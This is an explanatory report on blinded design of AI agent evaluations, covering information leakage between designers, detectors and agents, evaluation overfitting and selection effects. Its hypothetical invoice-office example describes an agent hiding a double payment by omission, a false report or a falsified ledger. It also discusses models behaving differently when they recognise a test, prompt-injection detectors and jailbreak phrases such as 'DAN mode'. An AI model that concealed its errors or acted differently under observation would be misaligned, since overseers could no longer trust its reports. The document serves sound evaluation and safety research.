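# Blinded Design of AI Evaluation Environments, and How Information Leaks Between Designer and Evaluated Agent

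## What is a blinded evaluation design, and who is kept from seeing what?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to open files, send messages and run programs, and chooses its next step from the results. Developers and outside researchers test agents for misbehaviour by examining what they do in simulated worlds. Language models now write many of these worlds, so the people who configure those models can withhold information from them.

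A blinded evaluation design withholds specified information from a component so that the information cannot shape that component's work. The model that writes the evaluation's world, or proposes what to measure in it, does not see the detectors that will flag misbehaviour or the criteria that will grade its severity. The concern is that a model with this information could build a world to fit the scoring, producing a clean result that would not hold elsewhere.

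### The parts of an agent evaluation

An agent reconciles invoices in the simulated accounts office of a small company. It has a mailbox, a folder of supplier invoices, a ledger and a tool that releases payments. It must match the month's invoices against the orders, pay what is due and send the finance manager a closing report. One supplier has billed the same delivery twice, under two invoice numbers, for €8,400 each time, and the agent pays both. It later discovers its mistake when it opens the supplier's monthly statement, which lists only one delivery. It can report the double payment, leave it out of the report, or go further and alter the ledger to hide it.

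The *substrate* is the world in which the evaluated agent acts. It consists of the mailbox, the invoices, the ledger, the payment tool and any simulated colleagues who answer email, but not the code that scores the agent. The *task* is the instruction to reconcile, pay and report. The *record of the run* contains every message, every tool call with its result, and the closing report.

A program computes *scoring features* from that record. These are observable quantities, such as how many payments went out per delivery, whether the agent opened the statement after paying, and how many ledger entries it changed afterwards. A *detector*, which may be a fixed rule or a language model that reads the record, then determines whether a given behaviour occurred. In the invoice office, it flags an omission when the agent has seen the statement but leaves the double payment out of its closing report.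 The *severity criteria* are a written scale for how bad a detected omission is. Here they depend on the money lost and how actively the agent hid the mistake. Silence about a small sum that the supplier will refund anyway rates near the bottom of the scale, and a falsified ledger entry covering the full €8,400 rates near the top.

Some runs will not fit this scheme. An agent that spots the duplicate at once and pays only one invoice has no mistake to omit from its report, so counting the report as honest would credit the agent for resisting a temptation it never faced. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the language models inside telephone voice agents, handles the same problem by marking such a criterion "not applicable" and dropping it from the score. If the criterion doesn't apply in most runs, the evaluation measures very little. Whoever writes the office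 therefore has to make both the mistake and its discovery likely, which requires knowing at least something about the purpose.

### Who needs to know what

The *designer* is the model or subagent that writes the substrate or proposes the scoring features. A subagent is a model instance that another agent starts for one task, with its own context. To write the invoice office, a designer needs the setting, the tools, the task, and the instruction that one delivery must appear on two invoices and a later document must reveal the duplication. It does not need to be told that the detector reads the closing report, or that altering the ledger counts as worse than not mentioning the duplication.

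This line is not sharp, because a capable model that reads "plant a mistake which the agent will discover" can guess that somebody means to check what the agent does next. Blinding can hide the details of the detector much more easily than it can hide the general purpose of the test.

Whoever writes the detector has nearly the opposite needs. They need a definition of the behaviour, the format of the record, and which invoice is the duplicate, but not the wording of the emails. The *orchestrator*, the program or agent that starts the other components and passes material between them, handles everything. If it is ordinary code, it passes on only the files named in that code. If it is a language model that writes the designer's brief in its own words, details of the detector can end up in the brief. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) gives a further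 reason to distrust a central agent. Its framework generates tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour, and a model controlling that process could itself be inclined to subvert controls. The framework therefore gives each subagent only partial knowledge of the system.

For the invoice office, a blinded division of information could look like this:

| Role | Receives | Does not receive |
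|---|---|---|
| Designer of the substrate | Setting, tools, task; the instruction to include a duplicate invoice and a document that reveals it | Detector, severity criteria, results of runs |
| Designer of the scoring features | Task, description of the substrate, format of the record | Detector, severity criteria, results of runs |
| Author of the detector and severity criteria | Definition of the behaviour, format of the record, which invoice is the duplicate | Which agents will run, and their results |
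| Evaluated agent | Task, tools, whatever files it opens | Everything about scoring; the fact that this is a test |
| Judge of severity | Record of the run, severity criteria | The designer's brief; which model ran, and under which experimental condition |
| Orchestrator | All of it, in order to pass it on | Nothing |

MTVA-Bench contains a published table of the same kind. The benchmark has 490 scenarios, spread over 49 agent configurations and seven languages. In each, one language model plays a caller and a mock backend answers the evaluated agent's tool calls. In 53 of the scenarios a program also garbles some of the caller's words or splits a sentence into several messages, as the speech-recognition stage of a real call might. Mishra and colleagues divide a scenario as follows:

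| Part of the scenario | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| The caller's situation, known and unknown facts, and ordered plan | Simulated caller |
| Operating instructions, tools, the public conversation | Evaluated agent |
| Hidden backend state and prepared tool responses | Simulated backend |
| Expected actions, grading criteria, excerpts from the instructions | Evaluators |
| Planned recognition errors and split messages | The program that damages the text, and the judge of the conversation |

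In one scenario, a dairy cooperative's agent telephones a farmer for her milk estimate. A simulated caller plays the farmer, and its private brief states that she will supply no milk because a cow has mastitis, and that she gives the reason only when asked. The evaluated agent sees only its 38,812-character operating document and 18 tool descriptions. The backend confirms the entry only if the agent sends the right collection centre, the evening shift and the category for cattle health. Mishra and colleagues argue that a caller with access to the backend's state would give the agent answers that it should have to get through its tools. A judge with access to the expected outcome would grade against that outcome and neglect what actually happened.

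They also divide the grading. Program code checks the tool calls. One language-model judge rates the call against the scenario's rules, and it sees the code's findings only after the harness has removed the verdicts and importance weights. Another judge rates how the conversation went, without seeing the goal, the hidden state or the expected actions. They argue that this division reduces anchoring, because a fluent transcript can sway the verdict on the tool calls, and knowing the intended outcome can influence the rating of the conversation. That is plausible, but they do not compare these graders with one that sees everything. Their nine controlled probes, pairs of calls that differ in one planted defect, test only whether the graders react to the defect.

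MTVA-Bench does not blind its designer either. A single model, gpt-5.6-sol, generated the scenarios, each with its own action checks and criteria, and the researchers then reviewed them. The benchmark separates only the components that run and grade a call, and only after the scenario exists.

### Where the idea comes from

Medicine and physics used blinding long before anyone tested language models. In a double-blind trial, as most people understand it, neither the patients nor the clinicians know who receives the treatment. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, dates the first double-blind randomised trial to 1948, when Hill tested an antibiotic against tuberculosis. He also describes an early case from physics, in which Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. Dunnington needed to know the angle between the electron source and the detector. He had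 his machinist pick an angle around 340 degrees, and he measured it accurately only when he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish.

Dunnington hid the answer from himself, a practice called *blind analysis*. In a *Nature* essay, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist, urged other sciences to adopt it. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that colleagues who seem to recognise the term usually think he means double-blind trials. In blind analysis, a computer shows researchers altered results, with random noise, a systematic shift or scrambled labels, until they have made their analytic decisions. They may do further analysis after seeing the true results, but they must report it as "post-blind", and readers should trust it less.

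The KTeV experiment in particle physics needed only one line of arithmetic. Its fitting program displayed

$$x_{\text{shown}} = s \cdot x_{\text{true}} + C, \qquad s \in \{+1, -1\},$$

where the program drew both the sign $s$ and the constant $C$ at random and kept them hidden. The physicists could select data and settle corrections while watching $x_{\text{shown}}$. Because they did not know the sign, they could not even tell in which direction a change had moved the true result.

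The bias that blinding guards against can arise without dishonesty. Physicists use a cut-off to discard some of their data, and often a range of cut-offs would work equally well but give slightly different results. Someone who can see the result may choose the cut-off that gives the expected value. It is harder to establish whether this has happened often. Roodman points to a set of B-meson lifetime measurements that agree more closely than their stated uncertainties suggest they should. Chance would produce such agreement 1.5% of the time, though he draws no conclusion about any single measurement.

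*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) disputes another part of the case for blinding, the claim that historical jumps in accepted values are evidence of bias. The jumps coincide with large improvements in accuracy, which suggests that new techniques caused them, and blinding can obstruct the search for systematic errors. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives an anecdote in favor of blinding. After Luis Alvarez suggested a blind analysis to a group that claimed to have found free quarks, the group published no further results on them. One anecdote is weak evidence, and MacCoun and Perlmutter themselves wanted researchers to treat the efficacy of blinding as an open empirical question.

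### Five things called "blind"

In medicine, the term "double-blind" has also proved ambiguous. *Who knew?* (Lang and Stroup, 2020) cites a survey in which 91 physicians gave 17 different answers about which groups are blinded in a "double-blind" trial. Of 83 published trials labelled double-blind, 41 did not identify any blinded group. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, the 2010 edition of CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised trials, told researchers to drop the term and state who was blinded, to what, and how. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which replaces that edition, opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's demand that readers should not have to infer what investigators probably did. Lang and Stroup propose a standard table that lists each group, the information withheld from it, the method, and whether the blind held. MTVA-Bench's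 table has no column for whether the blind held, though its harness rejects any caller turn whose speech reveals an internal field name.

The word "blinded" is also ambiguous in AI evaluation, where it covers at least five arrangements. In a blinded design as defined above, the designer does not see the detectors. For example, the subagent that writes the invoices and emails never reads the rule about the closing report.

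A scorer can also be blind to how the world was built, as the conversation judge in MTVA-Bench is. In the invoice office, a judge who rates severity and has read the designer's brief knows that the duplicate was planted, and may mistake a careless report for concealment.

In other designs, the judge does not see the experimental condition. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the measured safety of six models when called directly and when wrapped in scaffolds, which are programs that break a request into steps or add a critic. Before a language model judged a response, a cleaning step was meant to remove traces of the scaffold and anything that identified the model. Only 19.3% of the 60,112 scored observations needed this, because a fixed rule, which expectations cannot bias, matched the other 80.7% against an answer key. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also hid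 the model and condition from its judges and from the human expert who audited all 450 reports. This arrangement is the closest to a blinded assessor in a medical trial. It protects comparisons between conditions, but it cannot correct an environment that someone built around the detector, because judging starts after the environment is finished.

An evaluation can also be blind in the sense that nobody tells the agent it is being tested. Kumarage and colleagues forbid their prompts to contain words such as "test", "benchmark" or "assessment", but a model may still infer that it is being tested. Across 1,052 scenarios, glm-4.7 showed risky behaviour in 70.53% of cases, while its successor glm-5 did so in 14.45%. The drop is equally consistent with glm-5 being better aligned and with it being better at recognising tests, and Kumarage and colleagues decline to choose between these explanations.

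The same framework uses "blind" in the way most likely to mislead readers of this report. Its "blind generation" means that the model writing scenarios does not see the scenarios already written. This is meant to increase variety, since a model shown examples tends to produce small variations on them. A separate critic compares each draft with a memory bank of accepted scenarios and sends back drafts that are too similar. However, the generator learns a good deal about the scoring, because its input includes the full definition of the risk, the behavioural indicators, the detection signals and the signal expected from that type of scenario. It never sees the weighted grading criteria, which another subagent writes later for each accepted scenario, but it has seen the signals from which they derive.

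### Three directions of leakage

*Leakage* occurs when information withheld from a component reaches it by any route. Information can leak from the scoring to the designer, from the designer or scorer to the evaluated agent, and from the agent's results back to the designer.

Suppose the model that designs the invoice office receives information that the detector searches the closing report for the double payment. It might then supply a report template with a line headed "errors and corrections", or one with room only for totals. Either template would greatly change the omission rate without any change in the agent's honesty. Clinical trials and physics experiments offer no close precedent for a leak in this direction, because researchers don't create the patients or electrons they study, whereas the designer model creates the agent's environment and can shape it to suit the detector.

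Leakage to the evaluated agent is closer to a patient in a medical trial discovering who has the placebo. A designer might name a file "duplicate_invoice_trap", describe one supplier in detail while giving only names for forty others, or leave the scorer's script in a folder that the agent can open. If the agent reports its mistake after seeing such clues, the evaluation has measured its behavior under examination instead of the ordinary office behavior it was meant to measure.

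Leakage from the results to the designer is the hardest of the three to notice, because it looks like ordinary improvement. Suppose the first version of the office yields two omissions in a hundred runs, and someone asks the designer to revise it until more agents fail. Each new count depends on the detector's rule, so after enough rounds the designer has fitted the office to that rule without seeing it, much as a physicist who watches the result can fit a cut-off to the expected answer. Plots can leak the result as well as numbers. The BABAR collaboration, which measured a difference between the decays of certain particles and their antiparticles, hid the numerical result and also altered the plots that would have shown the difference. Roodman reports that the physicists also could not draw the fitted curve over the data, because its shape would have revealed the answer.

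## Why does it matter what the designer knows?

*Evaluation overfitting* occurs when an evaluator gets a hoped-for result that depends on the particular test and does not carry over to new cases. That result may be a detector that catches every offence, an agent that commits none, or a benchmark that strong models fail. The term comes from machine learning, where a model can fit its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. In an agent evaluation, the simulated world can also fit too closely, because the designer wrote it around a known detector or revised it after seeing how models scored in it. Hiding the detector from the designer helps prevent the first problem but does much less to prevent the second.

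### Worlds written around a detector

Suppose the invoice office has a crude detector that searches the closing report for the duplicate invoice's number and flags the run if the number is missing. A designer that knows this rule has good reason to write an office in which it works. The designer may instruct the agent to list problem payments by invoice number. An honest report then always contains the number, and an agent can hide the double payment by leaving out its line. Most agents that hide the payment in this office do so this way, and the detector catches nearly all of them.

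If the designer writes the simulated office without knowing the detector's rule, an agent might report, "I paid invoice 4471, which covers a second delivery." The detector passes the run because the report includes the invoice number, but the sentence is false, and the agent has read the statement that proves it false. By any sensible severity criteria, this is worse than not mentioning the invoice.

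How much this matters depends on how often concealment takes each form. Let $w_f$ be the share of concealments that take form $f$, and $r_f$ the share of those that the detector catches. Its overall catch rate is

$$R = \sum_f w_f\, r_f .$$

Suppose the detector catches 95% of silent omissions and 5% of misstatements. In an office designed around the detector, where 90% of concealments are silent, the share it catches is $R = 0.86$. In an office where only 40% are silent, $R = 0.41$. If an agent conceals its mistake in 50 of 100 runs in each office, the detector will catch 43 concealments in the first and about 20 in the second, even though the agent is equally honest in both. Someone who checks the detector by hand, reading only runs from the first office, will find five misstatements among the 50 concealments and may well dismiss them as oddities.

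Yang (2026) measured a small case of this kind of fit in *AgentTrust*, a filter that allows, warns about or blocks each tool call before an agent executes it, mainly using 170 written rules. Yang also wrote the 300 scenarios used to test it. Some use invented addresses such as evil.com, which four optional rules match. The filter gave the right verdict in 97.0% of scenarios with those four rules on and 95.0% with them off, and Yang uses 95.0% as the headline figure. The difference is only about six scenarios, but the four rules would not help against an attacker who used a different address.

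The same scenarios also barely tested an important part of the filter. AgentTrust has a component that undoes disguises in shell commands, such as hiding the deletion program behind a variable. Removing this component changed nothing on the 300 scenarios, few of which contain disguised commands. On a second set of 630 scenarios, about 95 of them disguised, removing it raised the share of dangerous actions that the filter failed to stop from 6.4% to 15.7%.

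### Detectors on unfamiliar cases

Much larger gaps appear when a detector is applied to material that its author did not have in mind. Security teams simulate attacks on their own systems and then write rules to detect such attacks. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) automates this work. A tool sent 17 attack prompts to a deliberately vulnerable chatbot, and eight succeeded. A fixed procedure then turned each of the eight into a detection rule, using a template for its category of attack. To check that the rules worked at all, Maiorano built a log entry from each rule's own first keyword. All seven rules checked this way fired. Maiorano calls the check self-referential and claims nothing more for it.

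The next test used 50 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests that the templates' author had not seen. The rules for prompt injection and jailbreaks matched none of the prompts.

A change of domain explains nearly all of that zero. The rules looked for phrases typical of jailbreaks, such as "DAN mode" or "developer mode". Jailbreaks are prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions, whereas AdvBench consists of plain requests, such as one for a guide to identity theft. The result is therefore poor evidence that the rules were too closely fitted to the 17 original prompts. Testing that would require unseen jailbreak prompts, and neither of Maiorano's two outside collections consists of them. The zero does show that the perfect score on the rules' own keywords had little to do with catching harmful requests in general.

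Maiorano then revised the template, adding 19 terms for harmful subjects and two patterns that pair a verb such as "create" with a harmful object. The new rules matched 31 of the 50 AdvBench prompts in a prototype and 30 in the full system. They matched only 15 in a real log-search engine, because it handled letter case and some of the patterns differently. But AdvBench was no longer an unseen test. Maiorano explains the earlier failure by quoting AdvBench prompts about identity theft and malware, and both terms are on the new list. On HarmBench, another public collection, the revised rules matched 7 of 50 prompts in the same search engine. Overfitting is not the only possible explanation for the drop from 15 to 7, since HarmBench includes subjects such as chemical synthesis that the patterns do not target, and some of the difference could be chance in samples of 50.

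Yang reports doing something similar with the 630 scenarios, which were written after the rules were frozen. Whenever a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The filter's 96.7% score therefore comes from a set Yang had already used to correct the filter, and Yang warns readers not to treat it as a result on unseen material.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) offers better evidence because its controls help separate the possible causes. Liu studied prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or database entry that an agent will read. Many developers use a small classifier to screen every tool output before the agent sees it. Liu tested fifteen such detectors, along with two general language models acting as judges, on the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails,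 tables and programming answers with attacks inserted.

Labelling the material reliably took some care. Both agent benchmarks come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu executed these calls without any language model, so the outputs were harmless by construction, then planted attacks in the data and executed the same calls again. An output that differed from its clean twin counted as injected. For each detector and test set, Liu chose the threshold at which the detector flagged 1% of the harmless outputs, because a detector that raises more false alarms than that will keep stopping legitimate work. The share of attacks caught at that threshold varied enormously:

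| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

Across all fifteen detectors, the ranking on BIPIA had almost no relation to the ranking on AgentDojo. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.01.

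Liu found that PIGuard had not simply memorised BIPIA's attacks, although its developers had trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. The 95.1% comes from attacks that do not appear in PIGuard's training data, and including the half of BIPIA's attacks that do appear there raises the figure only to 97.9%. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying an attack it had seen and 55.8% of those carrying one it had not, so having seen the attack text did not help it when that text appeared in a tool output. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and Liu's search found no attack text that it shared with the benchmarks.

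Here too a change of domain accounts for most of the gap, but in this study the effect of domain is itself the finding, since it was the form of the input that carried over. Domain doesn't explain everything, because τ-bench's tool outputs should be about as foreign to PIGuard as AgentDojo's, yet PIGuard caught half the attacks on τ-bench. Part of the trouble on AgentDojo was false alarms. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught roughly three quarters of the injected outputs, but it also flagged a fifth of the harmless ones and gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score. When Liu raised the threshold enough to let such messages through, almost every attack got through too. The kinds of attack also differ between the benchmarks. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough about their training data for an audit, so the explanation is based on two of the fifteen detectors.

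In both studies, someone built a detector from cases. A designer who knows the detector builds cases from it instead, and the cases and detector end up resembling each other in the same way. A detector validated in invoice offices written around it is in the same position as PIGuard on BIPIA. This last step is an argument by analogy, since neither study compared a designer who knew the detector with one who did not.

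### Scenarios kept because a model failed them

A designer that has never seen the detector can still overfit by looking at results. Suppose models A and B each fail 30 of 100 scenarios, and their failures are independent. The evaluators want a harder test, so they keep only the 30 scenarios that A failed. A fails all 30, while B fails about 9, the same 30% rate as before, because its failures don't depend on A's. On the new benchmark, A scores 0% and B scores about 70%, even though the two models are equally good.

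Keeping scenarios on which the two models disagree is fairer, but only between A and B. On average, A and B both fail 9 scenarios, only A fails 21, only B fails 21, and both pass 49. The table also includes model C, which is as good as A and B, fails independently of them, and was not used to select the scenarios.

| Scenarios kept | Number | A fails | B fails | C fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
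| Those that A failed | 30 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Those that exactly one of A and B failed | 42 | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Selecting on disagreement treats A and B alike and makes both look worse than C.

Real models tend to stumble over the same scenarios, which softens the effect. If each model fails a share $p$ of the scenarios and their failures have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A failed}) = p + \rho\,(1-p).$$

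With $p = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.5$, B fails about 20 of A's 30 scenarios instead of 9. Chance also affects a single model's results. If A has the same 30% risk of failing any scenario on each attempt, it will fail about 9 of the 30 when the evaluators run it again. Rerunning the model on the scenarios selected because it failed them is an easy way to find out how much of the difficulty was luck.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of such selection on 18 language models. They took one model as the "adversary", trained many weak classifiers on its internal representations, and removed every test item that these classifiers usually got right. In MNLI, one of their tasks, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between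 80% and 90% on the full test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Scores fell disproportionately for models built on the same pretrained base as the adversary, as A's does in the example. The ranking of the other models changed with the choice of adversary, though Phang and colleagues note that this may be noise, since models whose scores fall within a ten-point range change places easily. They also found that filtering kept too many items on which annotators had disagreed, so some of the added difficulty may have come from questions without a clear answer.

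Designers can also select problems that a model is able to solve. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), the researchers kept only generated problems that GPT-5 could solve, to check that the answers were right. They concede that this would make the set a worse benchmark, because it probably favours models related to GPT-5, but they wanted the problems for training.

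### A benchmark built by refinement

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, used both revision and selection, and described both clearly. Their benchmark tests whether an agent meets requirements that a user would expect but does not state. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's wireless earphones so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earphone each. The agent must realise that it should switch the sound to mono and centre the balance, or each listener will hear only part of the programme. A language model simulates the phone from a single file that describes the phone, the available actions, the hidden rules and the grading criteria.

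The scenarios came from a loop in which a planning agent wrote a scenario and its criteria, and another model, drawn in turn from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families, attempted it. If the model succeeded, the planner received the full record of the attempt and changed the scenario, for example by adding a timing constraint or a required check. The loop ended when the model failed or the permitted rounds ran out. The planner was not blinded at all, since it knew the criteria and used the records of successful attempts to make the scenario harder.

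Human authors then refined the scenarios, and two independent experts checked that each requirement was discoverable and reasonable. Next, a "difficulty gate" kept a scenario only if at least one frontier model scored 70% or less on it and at least one scored 100%. The models included GPT-5.2, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Requiring a perfect score is a sensible safeguard because it proves that the scenario can be solved, but excluding scenarios on which every model scored above 70% changes what the final figures mean.

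Sirdeshmukh and Wetter scored 16 models on the resulting 205 scenarios, and the best, GPT-5.2-pro, met all criteria in 48.3%. They conclude that even the best models have substantial room for improvement, which may well be true, but the percentage does not measure how often an agent fails an ordinary request. Suppose all the models handle 80 of 100 ordinary requests, and one of them fails 8 of the remaining 20. Discarding the 80 easy requests raises its failure rate from 8% to 40%. In describing how they built the scenarios, they give the rule for discarding them but not the number discarded, so readers cannot correct for the selection.

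The ranking is more reliable than the level. The gate used several models, and comparisons are less distorted when it includes more of them. In the example above, with five equally good models in the gate instead of two, each would fail 36% of the surviving scenarios, against 30% for a model outside it. The attempts also rotated among models, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter say they checked the set for bias against any single model, but they give no figures.

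All five named gate models are among the 16 scored. GPT-5.2-pro, which is not named as a gate model, scored nearly 15 points higher than GPT-5.2, which is. Selection would favor GPT-5.2-pro in this comparison, but it would also score higher if it were simply a stronger model. Selection clearly did not outweigh large differences in ability, since Llama 4 Scout, also not named as a gate model, passed only 11.2%.

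### What the theory of reused test sets permits

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem. Analysts usually guard against overfitting with a *holdout set*, data they do not touch until the end, but it protects fully only the first time it is used. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that standard theory assumes analysts fix their hypotheses before seeing the data, whereas in practice people think of new ones after seeing how the old ones fared. Their later paper describes a classic demonstration of the danger by Freedman, in which an analyst takes pure noise, picks out the variables that happen to correlate with an outcome, fits a regression to the same data, and finds significant relationships that do not exist.

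A designer who chooses scoring features after looking at the invoice office's runs loses a statistical guarantee on the features' estimated averages. Suppose a feature has a value between 0 and 1, such as whether the agent opened the supplier's statement after paying. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), 185 independent runs are enough to estimate its average to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. For 100 features at once, 415 runs are enough, provided that the designer fixed all 100 before looking at those runs. If the choice of each feature depends on the results for the previous ones, the bound no longer applies.

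Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, introduced Thresholdout, a method for reusing a holdout set. It puts a program between the analyst and the holdout data. The analyst can use a separate training set freely, and submits a feature to the program, which computes the feature's average on both sets. If the two averages agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training average. The analyst could already calculate that, so the answer reveals only that the two agree. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

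The number of questions can provably grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than the square of that size. The noise and the scarcity of real answers keep the analyst from learning quirks specific to the holdout data.

However, a few hundred runs are far too few for this guarantee. Using the theorem's constants, answering 100 questions with a budget of five disagreements, at the same accuracy and confidence as before, requires about 6.9 million held-out runs. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) tightened the bounds, and the method may do better in practice than its proof guarantees. But other results in the same literature rule out unlimited reuse, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticises the reusable holdout for tolerating too few bad hypotheses. It proposes a mechanism that accepts a wider range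 of hypotheses and suggests using it to confirm them before publication.

A simpler result in the 2015 paper is more useful for a small evaluation. If everything the analyst has learned from the holdout set fits into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories. An error that has probability $\beta$ for a feature chosen blind therefore has probability at most $2^k\beta$ for one chosen using that information. If a feature designer receives five yes-or-no answers about its proposals, the risk is multiplied by at most 32, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of error becomes at most 3.2%. If the designer reads whole transcripts, as the planner in *Implicit Intelligence* did, $k$ is so large that the bound is worthless. The bound gives a quantitative reason to limit feedback even where some is unavoidable.

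All of this applies to someone who revises the measurements on a fixed collection of runs, but not to a designer who revises the environment. Thresholdout's guarantee requires a holdout set drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Once the designer has moved the supplier's statement or added a suspicious colleague, the old runs come from a previous version of the office, and no analysis of them will estimate behaviour in the new one. These theorems also don't address whether the office resembled a real one to begin with.

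### Should a test be revised until it is hard?

Evaluators can fairly object that an easy test wastes effort. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes how two models can look nearly tied on a benchmark full of easy questions and still differ clearly on the harder ones that people care about. The objection is even stronger in safety testing. Evaluators learn little about how an agent conceals its mistakes from a simulated office that produces two omissions in a hundred runs, and someone will have to revise the office if the evaluation is to observe the behaviour at all.

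The objection holds for some conclusions but not others. If an agent falsifies a ledger in one office out of five hundred, it has still falsified a ledger, however the evaluators found that office. A search for failures can show that a failure is possible, and revising scenarios based on results is a good way to search. But the search cannot show how often models fail in ordinary use, or fairly rank models that were used in it to different extents.

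The difficulty also has to come from the part of the task that is meant to be hard. A loop that changes a scenario until a model fails cannot by itself tell a demanding scenario from a broken one. In the invoice office, for example, an agent might fail only because it could not open the supplier's statement, which is not concealment. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers removed tasks that an automatic audit had flagged as defective from five benchmarks, four of them for programming or terminal work. The average score rose on all five, so some of the apparent difficulty probably came from the defects. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) asks benchmark builders to report whether a reference solution passes, whether an empty one fails, whether the necessary tools are reachable, and whether the observed failures happened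 at the step that was supposed to be hard.

Disclosing how tasks were selected solves part of the problem, and *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, is a useful example. Its builders started with 599 candidate tasks, but frontier models scored so well on them that the test could hardly separate the models. *APEX-Accounting* reports that the builders kept the ten hardest worlds from that pool, describes how they measured hardness, and names the three models they used for filtering: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Readers then know that the benchmark is deliberately hard and which models' scores the selection may have lowered. To recover the failure rate before filtering, they would also need the scores on the discarded tasks.

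A stronger remedy is to test on fresh cases. The evaluators can revise the recipe for the office as often as they like, then stop, generate new scenarios from the final recipe, run every model on them, and keep all the results. In the example of models A and B, both would fail about 30 of 100 fresh scenarios, which would show that the earlier gap came from selection. If the revisions had made the office harder for everyone, both models would fail more often on the fresh set too, and the evaluators could claim a harder test. If new scenarios cost too much, the evaluators can at least filter with models they do not intend to score, though Phang and colleagues' results suggest also avoiding close relatives of the scored models.

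## How is the barrier between designers built?

An *information barrier* keeps withheld information from a component by separating processes and files and limiting which messages are permitted. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a step-by-step description of one, including the prompts. Its system produces exercises for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Each exercise consists of an instruction, a starting state for the computer, and a program that scores the result. A model learns from the exercise by reinforcement learning, making many attempts and receiving a score for each.

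Wang (2026), in *We Spent a Year Building Verifiable Training Tasks for GUI Agents*, reports that PhD-level experts managed only three to five verified tasks a day, even though nearly all of them had a coding agent drafting the scoring scripts in a side window. But if one agent does the whole job, building the solved state and writing the scoring program, it tends to check for its own construction steps instead of whether the task is done. For example, if its script highlighted late invoices in a particular yellow, the scoring program may look for that exact shade and fail an agent that chose another. CUA-Gym therefore splits the job between two agents and controls what passes between them.

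### Two agents and two machines

For each task, an orchestrator starts two virtual machines and two subagents, the Generator and the Discriminator. The Generator reads the task and writes two scripts. One puts the first machine into the initial state, and the other puts the second machine into the "golden" state, the state after a correct solution. The Discriminator works in a separate process with its own folder and cannot open either script. It inspects the two machines through an interface that reports their state, divides the task into sub-criteria, and writes a program that returns a score between 0 and 1.

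In one published exercise, a spreadsheet lists five employee numbers, and the agent must fill the next column with formulas that pad each number to five digits. The Generator's scripts leave that column empty on one machine and fill it with formulas on the other. The Discriminator's program gives 0.4 for a correct formula in the first cell, 0.3 for correct formulas in the other four, and 0.3 if every formula refers to the right employee number.

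The access rights are as follows:

| Material | Generator | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction and its context | Reads | Reads |
| Guide to the application | Reads | Reads |
| The two setup scripts | Writes | No access |
| State of the two machines | Reads | Reads |
| Scoring program | No access | Writes |
| Review after each round | Reads | Writes |

The paper's main text mentions only the task and the two environments as the Discriminator's sources, but this table adds the context and a guide to the application. The context is a description written along with the task by another agent, whose prompt requires it to include the expected outcome, with exact values and checkpoints for partial credit. The guide contains templates for both setup scripts and scoring programs. The barrier therefore hides how the Generator built the solved state, but not what a solution should look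 like. This is reasonable, since nobody can score a task without knowing what counts as finished. However, an error in the context reaches both the Generator and the Discriminator, and they may then agree on a wrong answer.

The orchestrator accepts an exercise only when five conditions hold:

1. The script for the initial state runs without an error.
2. The script for the solved state runs without an error.
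3. The scoring program gives the solved state exactly 1.0.
4. The scoring program gives the initial state exactly 0.0.
5. The scoring program contains none of six forbidden patterns.

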